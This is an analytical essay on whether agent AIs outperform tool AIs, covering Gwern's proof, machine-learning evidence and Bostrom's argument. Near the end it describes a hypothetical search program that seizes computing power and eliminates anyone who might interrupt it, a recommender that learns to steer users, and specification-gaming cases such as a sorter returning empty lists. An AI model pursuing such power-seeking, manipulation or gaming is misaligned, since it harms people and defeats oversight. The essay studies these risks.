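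Anthropic analyzed how people use its coding agent and found that success depended on how well the user understood the problem, whether or not they had training in programming. This finding deserves some caution because the company sells the agent and used its own data. If it is right, coding agents in 2026 resembled the middle period of advanced chess, when the program did most of the playing but a person who understood the position could still improve the result.

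## The argument that an agent can always match a tool

People have a reason to drop a tool to save time and wages, even if its answers are better than an agent's, but some would keep it. A team with two years to find a new drug cares much more about good advice than about a few hours of delay, and will gladly pay people to read it. Gwern thought tools would lose these users too, because the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. The essay supports this with a very short argument in brackets, labelled a "trivial proof", and then a long survey of machine learning.

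### The proof

An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly as a tool would. A good agent does this when acting wouldn't help, so it does at least as well as the tool, and it does better when acting helps.

To put this in symbols, let T be the set of all possible tools, A the set of all possible agents, and V(x) the score that system x gets on some task. Since an agent can imitate any tool, T lies inside A, and therefore

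max V(x) over all x in A ≥ max V(x) over all x in T

This holds because adding numbers to a list never lowers the highest one. If the tools score 60, 70 and 80, adding an agent that scores 75 leaves the highest score at 80, and adding one that scores 90 raises it to 90.

The proof shows only that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. Gwern acknowledged that a reader could accept it and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. Gwern thought the best tool was "probably worse, and possibly much worse" than the best agent, but this stronger claim requires evidence that particular actions help.

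What counts as an action also matters. Gwern counts any choice, including which examples to study and how long to think about each, but Karnofsky's tool could make all of those choices. Suppose an agent beats a tool in Gwern's sense, which computes on fixed data, only because the agent chooses its own examples. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could also choose its examples and then merely display its answer, so it would do just as well as the agent.

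### The best possible system and the trained one

Engineers train a system with limited data and computing power, and the result falls short of the best possible system in its set by some amount, which can be called its learning loss. Systems with more options are often harder to train because they have to learn which options are worth using. The table uses invented scores out of 100 to show how this can reverse the ranking.

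| | Best possible score | Learning loss | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, small training budget | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Agent, small training budget | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Tool, large training budget | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Agent, large training budget | 90 | 6 | 84 |

The trained agent outscores the tool only when its best possible score exceeds the tool's by more than its extra learning loss. With the small budget, the agent's best possible score is 10 points higher but its learning loss is 15 points greater, so the tool scores higher even though the proof is correct. With the large budget, the extra loss shrinks to 4 points and the agent scores higher.

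Gwern addressed this by attaching two conditions to the proof. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help. Where acting does help, its horizon, meaning how far ahead its results count, must be long enough for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. Suppose an agent running a warehouse makes $50,000 worth of mistakes while it tries out new arrangements, and then saves $1,000 a day. It breaks even after 50 days. If the warehouse closes in a month, the owner would have done better with a tool, unless the agent knew in advance that experimenting was not worthwhile.

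Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern conceded that agents are harder to build than tools, can take much more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data. Gwern also called reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But Gwern still claimed that, given enough computing power and data, an agent eventually does better than a tool, and that its lead probably grows as tasks become harder and more valuable.

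There is a reason to doubt that the learning loss always shrinks so conveniently. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, pointed out that when a system gets its reward only after a long series of steps, and any step may lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 5 percent chance of ruining the attempt, about 60 percent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only about 0.6 percent of hundred-step attempts do. In a game, the system can return to an earlier position and try again, which it usually can't do in the real world. Training on existing text avoids this problem and offers far more material. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads about 2 million tokens, or word fragments, in a year, and expected future systems to train on about a trillion. At the worker's pace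 that would take 500,000 years. (They wrote 5 million, which seems to be a slip.)

Engineers can get around much of this by training a tool first and then letting it act. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved by playing against itself. An agent built this way starts with roughly the tool's abilities, so it has less to learn by trial and error. It can still get worse during the later training, but its builders can compare the two versions and keep the better one. This makes the proof more relevant to practice than the table might suggest. It also means that the agent may have gained most of its intelligence while it was still a tool.

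### The tool with its user

The proof compares an agent with a tool, but a tool accomplishes nothing until someone uses it, as a driver uses directions. Katja Grace similarly argued in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an advanced agent should be compared with a person using equally advanced tools. An agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 using an image generator.

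An agent working alone can't do everything that a tool and its user can do together, because it can't draw on what the user knows or do things that only the user is able or allowed to do. Since the agent may also have options that they lack, either could achieve the better result. If the agent can consult the same person, it can again do at least as well as the tool and its user, because it can show its plan, wait for approval and leave the person to carry it out, which is exactly how Karnofsky's tool works. The proof therefore shows only that giving a tool and its user the additional option of letting the machine act does not lower the best result they could get. It does not show whether the agent could do without the person.

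The economists Ide and Talamàs (2023) found a similar result for a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They modelled people who differ in knowledge and work on problems of varying difficulty. A person who cannot solve a problem may ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up the helper's time. The model adds AI as a supply of identical artificial workers with a fixed level of knowledge. In one version of the model, these workers can take on problems themselves or give advice. In the other, they can only advise, and a person must do the work.

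In the model, total output is strictly higher when the AI can work by itself. Advisers are useful only when people consult them, and there is far more computing power than people have time to use. An autonomous system could use the idle power to produce something even if it solved only 40 percent of problems. If the advisers know too little, nobody consults them at all.

The economists' comparison is fairer than Gwern's because it pairs every adviser with a human user. But they give both kinds of AI the same knowledge, which assumes that autonomy adds nothing to the learning loss. A failed attempt in their model produces nothing and does no damage, whereas a real autonomous system can delete a database or order the wrong drug. Their result shows that autonomy is valuable when machine time is abundant and mistakes do little damage, but it doesn't settle the other cases.

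By Gwern's reasoning, the best pairing of a person and an AI adviser does at least as well as the better of the two working alone, because the person can always ignore the adviser or always follow it. Experiments on people working with AI are a reason to be cautious about this kind of argument. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two. People could have deferred to whoever was right, but they evidently didn't know when to do so. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations were more successful at tasks in which people outperformed the AI and at tasks that involved creating content.

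These experiments weaken the case for combining a tool with a human user as much as they weaken the proof, because adding a person to a stronger AI may make the result worse, as it did in advanced chess. The experiments also used weaker AI systems than those of 2026, so it is hard to say in which tasks people still have an advantage.

Grace listed three advantages an agent might still have over a person with a tool. There might be no equivalent tool, if training a sufficiently capable system always produced an agent. An agent also knows the final goal at every stage of a task, whereas a tool that handles one part does not. And people use their own abilities more smoothly than they use a device. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it routinely in shops, while someone with a calculator often won't bother to take it out. For a large financial decision, though, taking out the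 calculator is little effort. Grace therefore guessed that the agent's advantage might be small for large, important tasks, such as major scientific research, and bigger for quick ones. But a research project may consist of thousands of small steps, and the effort of using a tool for each one could add up.

Barak and Edelman applied the same comparison to strategy. They imagined two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expected the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage, because the world becomes so unpredictable over long periods that extra intelligence stops improving forecasts. As evidence they cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4. This is rather weak evidence, since companies choose their heads for many other qualities, and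 differences among people may reveal little about a system far outside the human range. A reader also objected that an AI needs to find only one field in which deep strategy gives an advantage. Moreover, only the AI advisers in the human-run firm are clearly tools in Karnofsky's sense. The AI engineers may be agents, since Barak and Edelman distinguished systems by whether their goals were short-term or long-term, and their short-term systems include self-driving cars and trading programs.

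### Performance and safety

V can be any score. If V measured how much money a system steals, the best agent would steal at least as much as the best tool. The proof therefore ranks systems by performance and has no implications for which of them is safe. The same reasoning shows that the worst agent scores no higher than the worst tool, since adding numbers to a list never raises the lowest one.

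The proof also assumes that a system's value depends only on what it does, so an agent that only answers questions is worth as much as a tool that gives the same answers. A buyer may disagree, because an agent that has never transferred the buyer's money might do so tomorrow, while a tool cannot. The AI Impacts essay noted that even a well-behaved system is costly to use if its users cannot confirm that it is well-behaved. They may have to pay for monitoring or restrict what it can access. Where trust matters, a buyer could reasonably prefer a tool that performs as well as the agent, or perhaps somewhat worse.

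A tool can be dangerous even though it is not an agent. Gwern observed that if a tool is trained on the routine decisions of experts, its data includes few of the situations that experts avoid, so it may give terrible advice as soon as something unusual happens.

### Losing on two counts

Omohundro, Sotala and Yampolskiy had argued mainly that people would abandon tools because human steps are slow and expensive. If that were the only disadvantage, tools could remain in fairly stable use in fields where nobody is in a hurry, and users who wanted the most intelligent machine available might stay with tools for that reason. Gwern argued that agents would also be better at inference and learning, so their users would win "on two dimensions (and not just one)". Even the drug researchers would then have a reason to switch. A world that relied on tools would be less stable than earlier writers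 had claimed, because a few people switching to agents would be more likely to lead others to follow.

If Gwern is right, a country that agreed to use only tools or oracles would give up scientific and medical knowledge as well as speed. Byrnes's suggestion that people could use an oracle's advice to build a better oracle would also be less attractive if an agent could do the same research better. Bostrom had warned that a tool with high enough abilities would start to find dangerous plans. Gwern replied that anyone who wants a tool that able must let it find such creative plans. Simple statistical models are safe and predictable, but nobody expects the world to give up neural networks for them.

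Some people would lose from the switch to agents, which may slow it down. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the least knowledgeable workers earn more when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their work, while the most knowledgeable earn more when it is autonomous. A government could therefore restrict autonomy to reduce inequality, even if it had no concern about safety, and accept the lower output. Gwern does not address this conflict when he writes that autonomous agents are what "we and the free market want."

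In a 2023 forum thread titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning in the end, since developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. That is good evidence that people want agents, but much weaker evidence that agents are more intelligent, because firms would do the same to save time and wages even if acting didn't help a system learn.

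## Evidence from machine learning that acting improves learning

Gwern's evidence that agents are more intelligent than tools comes mainly from a survey of machine learning research, much of it from 2014 to 2018. In this research, programs did better once they made choices that programmers had previously made for them or left to chance. Gwern counts any choice an algorithm makes as an action and sorts these choices by scope: within a single computation, within training, in the choice of data, in the design of the network, and in the environment outside the program.

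Most of the research concerns neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photo, into an output, such as the label "dog", using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Supervised learning adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the right answers in a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to make actions that earned high rewards more likely.

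### Choices within a computation and within training

Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, whose work Gwern cites, built a network that looks back at the original sentence as it translates. Before writing each word, it scores every word of the original for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and draws on the words in proportion to their weights. When it is about to write the French for "cat", most of the weight falls on "cat". Researchers call this attention, and Gwern credits it with many of the improvements in translation, image captioning and image recognition.

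Attention is an action only in a weak sense. The network computes its attention weights with ordinary arithmetic that supervised learning can adjust, so it can learn where to attend without rewards or trial and error. The Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, consists largely of attention, and OpenAI trained both models mainly on fixed collections of text. Attention therefore shows that a good tool makes many internal choices, which Karnofsky never denied.

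A network can also choose how long to compute. Alex Graves showed in 2016 how a network could learn to take more steps on hard questions and fewer on easy ones. Designers have to penalize each step, because a network trained only to reduce its errors will spend as long as it can on every question. Gwern points out that the right penalty depends on the price of computing and on how much people value a better answer. The benefit is mostly speed, since a network that stops early on easy photos can reach the same accuracy with less computing.

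Training involves choices as well. The standard method, gradient descent, shows the network a small batch of examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large steps can overshoot the best value and small ones slow training, so engineers usually set the step size from experience. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a second network to choose the updates for the first, and Ke Li and Jitendra Malik used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Other researchers had programs choose the batches so that a network trained more on the examples it still got wrong. All these programs act only on a network's parameters, and they make no decisions after training ends.

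### Choosing the data

A network trained on 99 dog photos and one cat photo will learn to answer "dog" every time, since that is right 99 percent of the time. It would learn much more from fifty of each. In active learning, the network selects the examples it would learn most from. Serena Yeung and colleagues went some way towards this in 2017, using reinforcement learning to teach a program to pick the YouTube search results most useful for training a classifier.

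The advantage can be large. Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and researchers want to find the melting point to within one degree. In each test, they heat a sample to one temperature and see only whether it melts.

If they pick the temperatures at random, they need on the order of 1,000 tests. The melting point lies somewhere between the hottest sample that stayed solid and the coolest one that melted, and a thousand random temperatures are about a degree apart on average. Nearly all of these tests are wasted, because once a sample has melted at 400 degrees, testing another at 700 gives no new information.

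If they choose each temperature after seeing the previous result, they need only about 10 tests. They start at 500 degrees. If the sample melts, they try 250, and if it doesn't, they try 750. Each test halves the range that could contain the melting point, so after 10 tests the range is 1,000/2¹⁰ degrees wide, or just under one degree.

In general, reaching an error of at most e, as a share of the whole range, takes about 1/e random tests or about log₂(1/e) chosen tests. The gap widens as the required precision rises.

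| Precision (e) | Random tests, roughly | Chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

Gwern takes these rates from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles and calls this a toy problem. The survey also covers more complicated rules, for which both numbers grow in proportion to d, a measure of how complicated the rule is. With d = 10 and a precision of 1 in 1,000, learning the rule takes on the order of 10,000 random examples or 100 chosen ones.

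Real problems are rarely this simple. If a thermometer sometimes misreads, one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so the researchers have to repeat tests. They also may not be able to test every case they want to. A doctor, for example, can't create a patient with a particular combination of symptoms and has to wait for one.

Choosing each temperature from the previous result is also slow when each test takes a week. The researchers can save time by running tests in batches. In the first week they can test 31 evenly spaced temperatures, which divide the range into 32 equal parts. In the second week they can test another 31 within the part that contains the melting point. This gives the same precision as the ten single tests, with 62 tests in two weeks instead of 10 in ten weeks.

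A tool in Karnofsky's sense can work this way. It prints 31 temperatures, waits for its user to report the results, and prints 31 more. The user approves two lists, and the tool gets nearly all the benefit of active learning. So the melting example is strong evidence against learning from a fixed dataset, but weak evidence against having a person in the loop. Having a person in the loop is a greater disadvantage when a program could run thousands of tests a second and make use of each result.

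Statisticians were getting similar benefits long before anyone applied neural networks to the problem. Gwern notes that researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the participants that a fixed trial would need. The people running these trials use a computer to calculate when to stop.

### Designing the network

Engineers traditionally design a neural network by choosing how many layers it has and what each layer computes. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to another network, which they called the controller. The controller specifies a new network one choice at a time, including the height, width and number of filters in each layer. A program then builds and trains the network, measures its accuracy on images held back from training, and uses that accuracy as the controller's reward.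 Over many rounds, the controller becomes more likely to generate the kinds of design that have produced accurate networks.

Zoph and Le tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best design got 4.47 percent of the test images wrong. They then added 40 filters to every layer, and the error fell to 3.65 percent. The best comparable human design ran slightly slower and had an error of 3.74 percent, a difference of nine images on the 10,000-image test set. Another human design had already reached 3.46 percent, using a technique that Zoph and Le had left out.

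*Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lists the search as taking 800 GPUs 21 to 28 days, or 46 to 61 years of work for a single GPU. The paper's own method found a network with 2.82 percent error in less than four hours on one GPU. The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware and the set of possible designs had changed, but the newer method works by gradient descent and needs no controller that learns from rewards.

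People also did some of the design work themselves. Zoph and Le decided where to put certain layers, made each of the controller's choices stand for a block of three layers, and tuned the winning design's training settings afterwards.

Zoph and Le tested whether the controller was learning anything useful by comparing it with random search, which tries designs at random and keeps the best. On Penn Treebank, a test of predicting the next word in a text, the controller's best design beat random search's best, and its top designs were also better on average. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) gave both methods the same amount of computing on CIFAR-10. After a short period of training, the best design from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search.

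Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, thought that researchers had not tested random search fairly. In two leading papers, random search had tried only one design and 24 designs on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tried thousands by training a single set of parameters that all the designs shared, so checking each one took very little compute. The network they found had an average error of 2.85 percent. DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent, had 2.76 percent, and ENAS, which uses a reinforcement learning controller like Zoph and Le's, had 2.91 percent in a rerun by other researchers.

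These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. In six runs of their random search, Li and Talwalkar got average errors from 2.85 to 3.00 percent. They also checked 12 papers on architecture search from leading conferences since 2018 and found none exactly reproducible from the published material.

Li and Talwalkar used a later set of possible designs instead of rerunning the 2016 experiment. In this set, the program designs one small block, which engineers then repeat many times. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that even a single random pick can do well when the set is well designed, which means that much of the success is due to the people who chose the set.

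Random search leaves some room for improvement. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NASBench-101, a benchmark for which the best network is already known. After trying 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66 percent accuracy, against 94.18 percent for the best network, so it made about 9 percent more errors.

Gwern predicted that networks designed by reinforcement learning would beat those designed by hand. The evidence supports the weaker claim that trying many designs automatically and measuring the results works well. Using a learning agent to choose the designs seems to matter much less. People designed the Transformer, which has arguably been more important than any design found by these searches.

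### Go with and without human games

The best evidence that acting improves learning comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a skilled human would play. It was right 57.0 percent of the time on positions it had not seen, while other research groups had reached 44.4 percent. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, making the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

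However, the human-trained network worked better than the stronger copy when used in AlphaGo's search. AlphaGo looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves, and uses the network to suggest which moves are worth examining. Silver and colleagues presumed that the human-trained network did this better because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

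Self-play was more useful for a second network, which looks at a position and estimates who will win. When trained on human games, this network memorised how particular games had ended. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had studied and 0.37 on new ones. Training it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234, so what it learned carried over to new games. The network learned by ordinary prediction from examples, but those examples existed only because another network had played the games.

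The 2016 version of AlphaGo got its strength from combining human games, self-play and search. Self-play improved a copy of the network trained on human games, but without search even that copy won only 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ranked as a good amateur. AlphaGo kept the original human-trained network for suggesting moves. Gwern gives self-play too much credit for this version by calling the human-trained stage a prelude to the self-play that took AlphaGo from professional to superhuman level.

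A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, showed that the human games were unnecessary. It introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves. The program searched ahead before each move, and its network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win the game. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

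To measure what self-play contributed, DeepMind trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 percent right to AlphaGo Zero's 49.0 percent. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but also drew on human data.

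This is a good experiment because the two networks had the same architecture and differed only in the source of their training data. The network that was better at predicting professional moves was worse at winning, which shows that imitating experts can limit how good a system becomes. Gwern's argument depends on cases like this, in which an agent performs much better than a tool and not merely faster.

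Learning by acting did not immediately fill every gap in a network's knowledge. Gwern mentions ladders, in which one player chases another's stones across the board. Networks trained only on human games can respond badly to them, because good players avoid the losing side of a ladder, so the data contains few examples. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero, which trained only on games against itself, learned them much later in its training than Silver and colleagues expected.

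Go also suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules always determine a winner, and losing harms no one. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. A hospital learning from its own decisions has to wait months for each result, and its mistakes harm patients.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about deployment than about training. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, while the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time, so looking ahead made the program far stronger. But a tool can look ahead too. AlphaGo Zero could calculate the best move and display it, and a human player could decide whether to play it. The program had to act to learn, but it acted only in simulated games, and nothing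 it learned there requires it to act by itself afterwards.

### Acting on people and machines

Outside simulations, Gwern argues that the need to act is greatest when success is rare. Suppose engineers record thousands of random movements of a robot arm and use them to teach a network to pick up a cup. Picking up a cup takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the recordings would probably contain no successful grip for the network to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess, learns from what went wrong and tries again can get closer each time.

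This argument depends on what data is available. Engineers could instead record a person guiding the arm, giving the network many successful grips to study. AlphaGo's first stage worked because people had already played many good games of Go. The need for a system to act is greatest where no expert can supply examples, or where the aim is to outperform the experts.

As a commercial example, Gwern quotes a 2019 talk about YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning for recommending videos. The old system predicted which video a user would watch next, while the new one took into account how each recommendation would affect what the user did later. The speaker called the new system the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

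YouTube's recommendation system became better at its job by learning how to change people, unlike a network that chooses which part of a sentence to read. Its success also depends on how YouTube measures improvement, since users who watch more videos may not be better off. It is probably the survey's clearest example of a system getting better at its task by acting in the world, and it also shows why somebody might not want a system to improve that way.

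### How many of these actions need an agent

Very few of the choices in the survey give a system any independence from its users. The table compares the levels by what each choice affects and whether the kind of tool Karnofsky described could make that choice.

| Level | What the system chooses | What the choice affects | Could a tool do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Where to look, when to stop | Its own answer | Yes |
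| Training | Step sizes, batches of examples | The parameters of a network | Yes |
| Data | Which examples to ask for | What people measure or label | Yes, if its user collects them |
| Design | The structure of a new network | Which networks a computer trains | Yes |
| Environment | Moves, movements, recommendations | A game, a machine, a viewer | Only in a simulation |

Gwern argues that many layers lie between the core of a program and the most distant thing it affects, with no sharp boundary between algorithm and environment, and that the more of these layers the program can model and control, the more it can do. Each step outward is small. For example, an engineer may let a program choose its training examples, then search the internet for new ones, and later run experiments to produce them.

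People can stop somewhere along the boundary even though it is gradual. A company can let a program choose how a network learns without letting it send email. Evidence that acting helps at one layer also isn't evidence that it helps equally at the next. The gain from attention doesn't show how much a medical system would gain from prescribing drugs without a doctor.

One of Gwern's own examples suggests that a small amount of choice may be enough. If each customer joins a random queue, some queues become very long. If each customer looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one, the longest wait falls sharply, and looking at three or more adds comparatively little. If acting works the same way elsewhere, a tool with a few carefully limited choices could get most of the benefit. That is far from certain, since queues are much simpler than medicine or business.

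Gwern originally criticized AIs that can only learn from data others have collected. Such AIs seem to be at a disadvantage in Go and active learning, and probably in robotics.

### Was reinforcement learning good enough?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a 2018 essay on Gwern's reading list, the Google researcher Alex Irpan argued that reinforcement learning usually needed an enormous amount of experience, that it was hard to write a reward that produced the behaviour people wanted, and that the same method could succeed or fail depending on its random starting point. If so, most organisations at the time had good reason to choose a supervised system, even if agents would win eventually.

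Gwern's own material supports this. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. An agent that explores randomly almost never scores, so it learns about as much as if it weren't an agent. Researchers had to develop better ways of exploring before reinforcement learning made progress on the game. The architecture searches had similar trouble and needed thousands of attempts for a small gain.

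The "yet" in the title of Irpan's essay limits his objection to what worked at the time, while Gwern's claim was about what happens given enough data and computing power. More computing power helps a great deal when a system can practise in a simulator, but much less when it must practise on patients.

### Barak's reply and reasoning models

Boaz Barak, whose essay with Edelman argued that long sequences of actions are hard to learn from, also replied to Gwern directly. He wrote that if the aim is to turn computing power into intelligence, it is hard to beat training a very large model to make predictions on fixed data. He thought tools and agents were better understood as suited to different tasks than as competitors. He did not dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he wasn't arguing that humans must always be in the loop.

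His example was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which Barak estimated took 99.9 percent of the computing. He called the result an "intelligence forklift" because it did the heavy lifting. A small stage of further training then turned it into a useful chatbot.

This seriously challenges the claim that agents are more intelligent because they act. An agent built from such a model may still perform better than the tool, but acting would explain only a small part of its ability.

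Barak's percentage is less convincing than his general point. The share of computing used for a stage of training doesn't show how much that stage contributes, because a short final stage may turn a model that few people can use into one that millions use. The figure is also specific to GPT-3.5, and AI companies have since used much more computing for reinforcement learning, so it no longer describes the strongest models.

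AlphaGo offers evidence for both sides. The 2016 program used a network trained on fixed data to suggest moves, as Barak would expect, but AlphaGo Zero did better without any human data, probably because it could produce all the experience it needed. Nobody has a simulator that does the same for law, medicine or ordinary conversation, so human text remains the best source of knowledge about them.

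Mathematics is somewhere in between, because a computer can check many answers automatically. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a large language model trained to predict text, given it mathematics and programming problems, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Both scores came from the same underlying model, so the comparison clearly favours reinforcement learning.

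Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues examined what such training adds in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to choose good solutions they could already produce, and made their answers less varied. Similarly, AlphaGo's network trained on human games suggested a wider range of useful moves than its reinforcement learning network. More or different reinforcement learning might add new abilities, so the result may not hold for every model.

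Based on the two experiments, the model with reinforcement learning is the better choice for someone who wants a correct answer on the first try. Someone who can easily check answers, for example by running a program's tests, may do as well by asking the original model many times. Neither model acts on anything outside the conversation, so both could serve as tools in Karnofsky's sense.

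## Search and planning inside a powerful tool

A system that only prints answers may do a lot of computation before it prints one. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that this computation could make a tool dangerous even if its makers gave it no control over anything outside the computer. He was asking whether goal-directed behaviour could appear in software that nobody had designed to pursue goals.

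### A criterion instead of instructions

Advocates of tool AI often say that software simply does what its programmers told it to do. Bostrom replied that this is true of every program, including dangerous agents, because the code determines the behaviour. If the phrase means that software behaves as its programmers intended, it is very often false of ordinary software. People can live with these failures because ordinary programs are too weak to do much damage, but a superintelligent program would be powerful enough to do a great deal.

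He granted that Excel is also safe because it has no ambitions. No part of it would take over the world if it were clever enough. An oracle might similarly take a description of a goal and return a plan, as Excel returns the sum of a column, with no preference about what anyone did with it.

Bostrom's objection concerned how people would have to build such an oracle. A programmer can spell out every step of adding a column of numbers, but for harder tasks nobody knows the steps, so programmers leave part of the work to the machine. Bostrom gave the example of spam filters. In a simple one, people choose the warning signs and the program learns only how much weight to give each. A better one finds and tests new warning signs itself, and a more sophisticated one could reason about the trade-offs its user faces. In the extreme case, the programmer states only a formal criterion of success, and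 the software searches for anything that meets it, using rules of thumb to narrow the possibilities. It then carries out the solution or, if it is an oracle, reports it.

One problem Bostrom expected was that a search could find a solution that met the programmer's criterion but was nothing like what the programmer wanted. If covering the planet with microscopic smiley faces satisfies the criterion and the search reaches that idea first, it will return that plan. An agent would carry out the plan itself, but an oracle's users could bring about the same result by following the plan without understanding what it would do.

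Trouble can also come from how the software searches. On a hard problem, it has to choose which areas to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to allocate its computing time, so it plans its own work. It scores these plans by a criterion too, such as the probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. Bostrom warned that the best-scoring plan might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt the search.

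Some invented numbers show how this could follow from a harmless-looking criterion. Suppose that each candidate solution has a 1 in 100 million chance of working, and the program can check a million candidates an hour for ten hours. Its chance of success is about 10 percent. If it uses the first hour to gain control of a hundred times as much computing power, it can check 900 million candidates in the remaining nine hours, and its chance of success rises above 99.9 percent. If the program can generate and carry out such plans, this one scores best, even though nobody programmed it to acquire computers.

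Bostrom did not think the software of 2014 came close to finding a plan for taking over the world. It would include extremely hard steps, such as inventing a weapon several generations ahead of existing ones, and even conceiving of the plan would probably take a model of the world as rich as a normal adult's. More computing power alone could not solve the problem, because the number of possible plans grows far too quickly for a program to try them all. He expected the danger to arrive with methods that got around this obstacle, the same methods that would make a general tool useful.

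Bostrom concluded that if such a tool was going to behave like an agent by accident, it might be better to build an agent on purpose. Designers could keep an agent's values clearly separate from its beliefs, so even though they couldn't foresee everything it would come to believe, they would know where to find the criteria it used to judge its plans. He did not rank agents above oracles, however. He still found oracles attractive because their operators could both confine them and choose their goals, and he wrote that settling which type was safest would take further research.

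### Odd solutions from blind search

Bostrom's examples were all of unintended solutions, and most came from evolvable hardware, a field in which a program varies circuit designs, tests each one on a physical board and breeds new designs from the best. One search was for a circuit that could tell frequencies apart. The winning design worked without a clock, which engineers normally consider necessary, and researchers estimated that a human engineer's version would have been ten to a hundred times larger. Some components that the circuit needed had no connection to its input or output, but influenced the rest through side effects such as electromagnetic coupling.

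Another search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without using a capacitor. It succeeded, though the researchers who examined the circuit at first concluded that it should not work. They then found that the tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial, and that the circuit was amplifying signals from nearby personal computers. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who published the experiment in 2002, also reported this, so Bostrom's account is correct. But the circuit passed its test by amplifying an outside signal instead of generating its own, and it would presumably have failed in a room without computers. The search kept whichever circuits scored well and had no knowledge of radio.

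His last example is biological. Experimenters who wanted smaller populations of flour beetles bred from the groups that stayed small. They got less fertile beetles, but also more cannibalism.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered many more such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Until then, most had circulated by word of mouth, since researchers tend to treat a ruined experiment as a nuisance to fix rather than a result.

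| What the researchers rewarded | What the search produced |
|---|---|
| A simulated creature's average speed over the ground during a ten-second life | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Output from a sorting program with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list |
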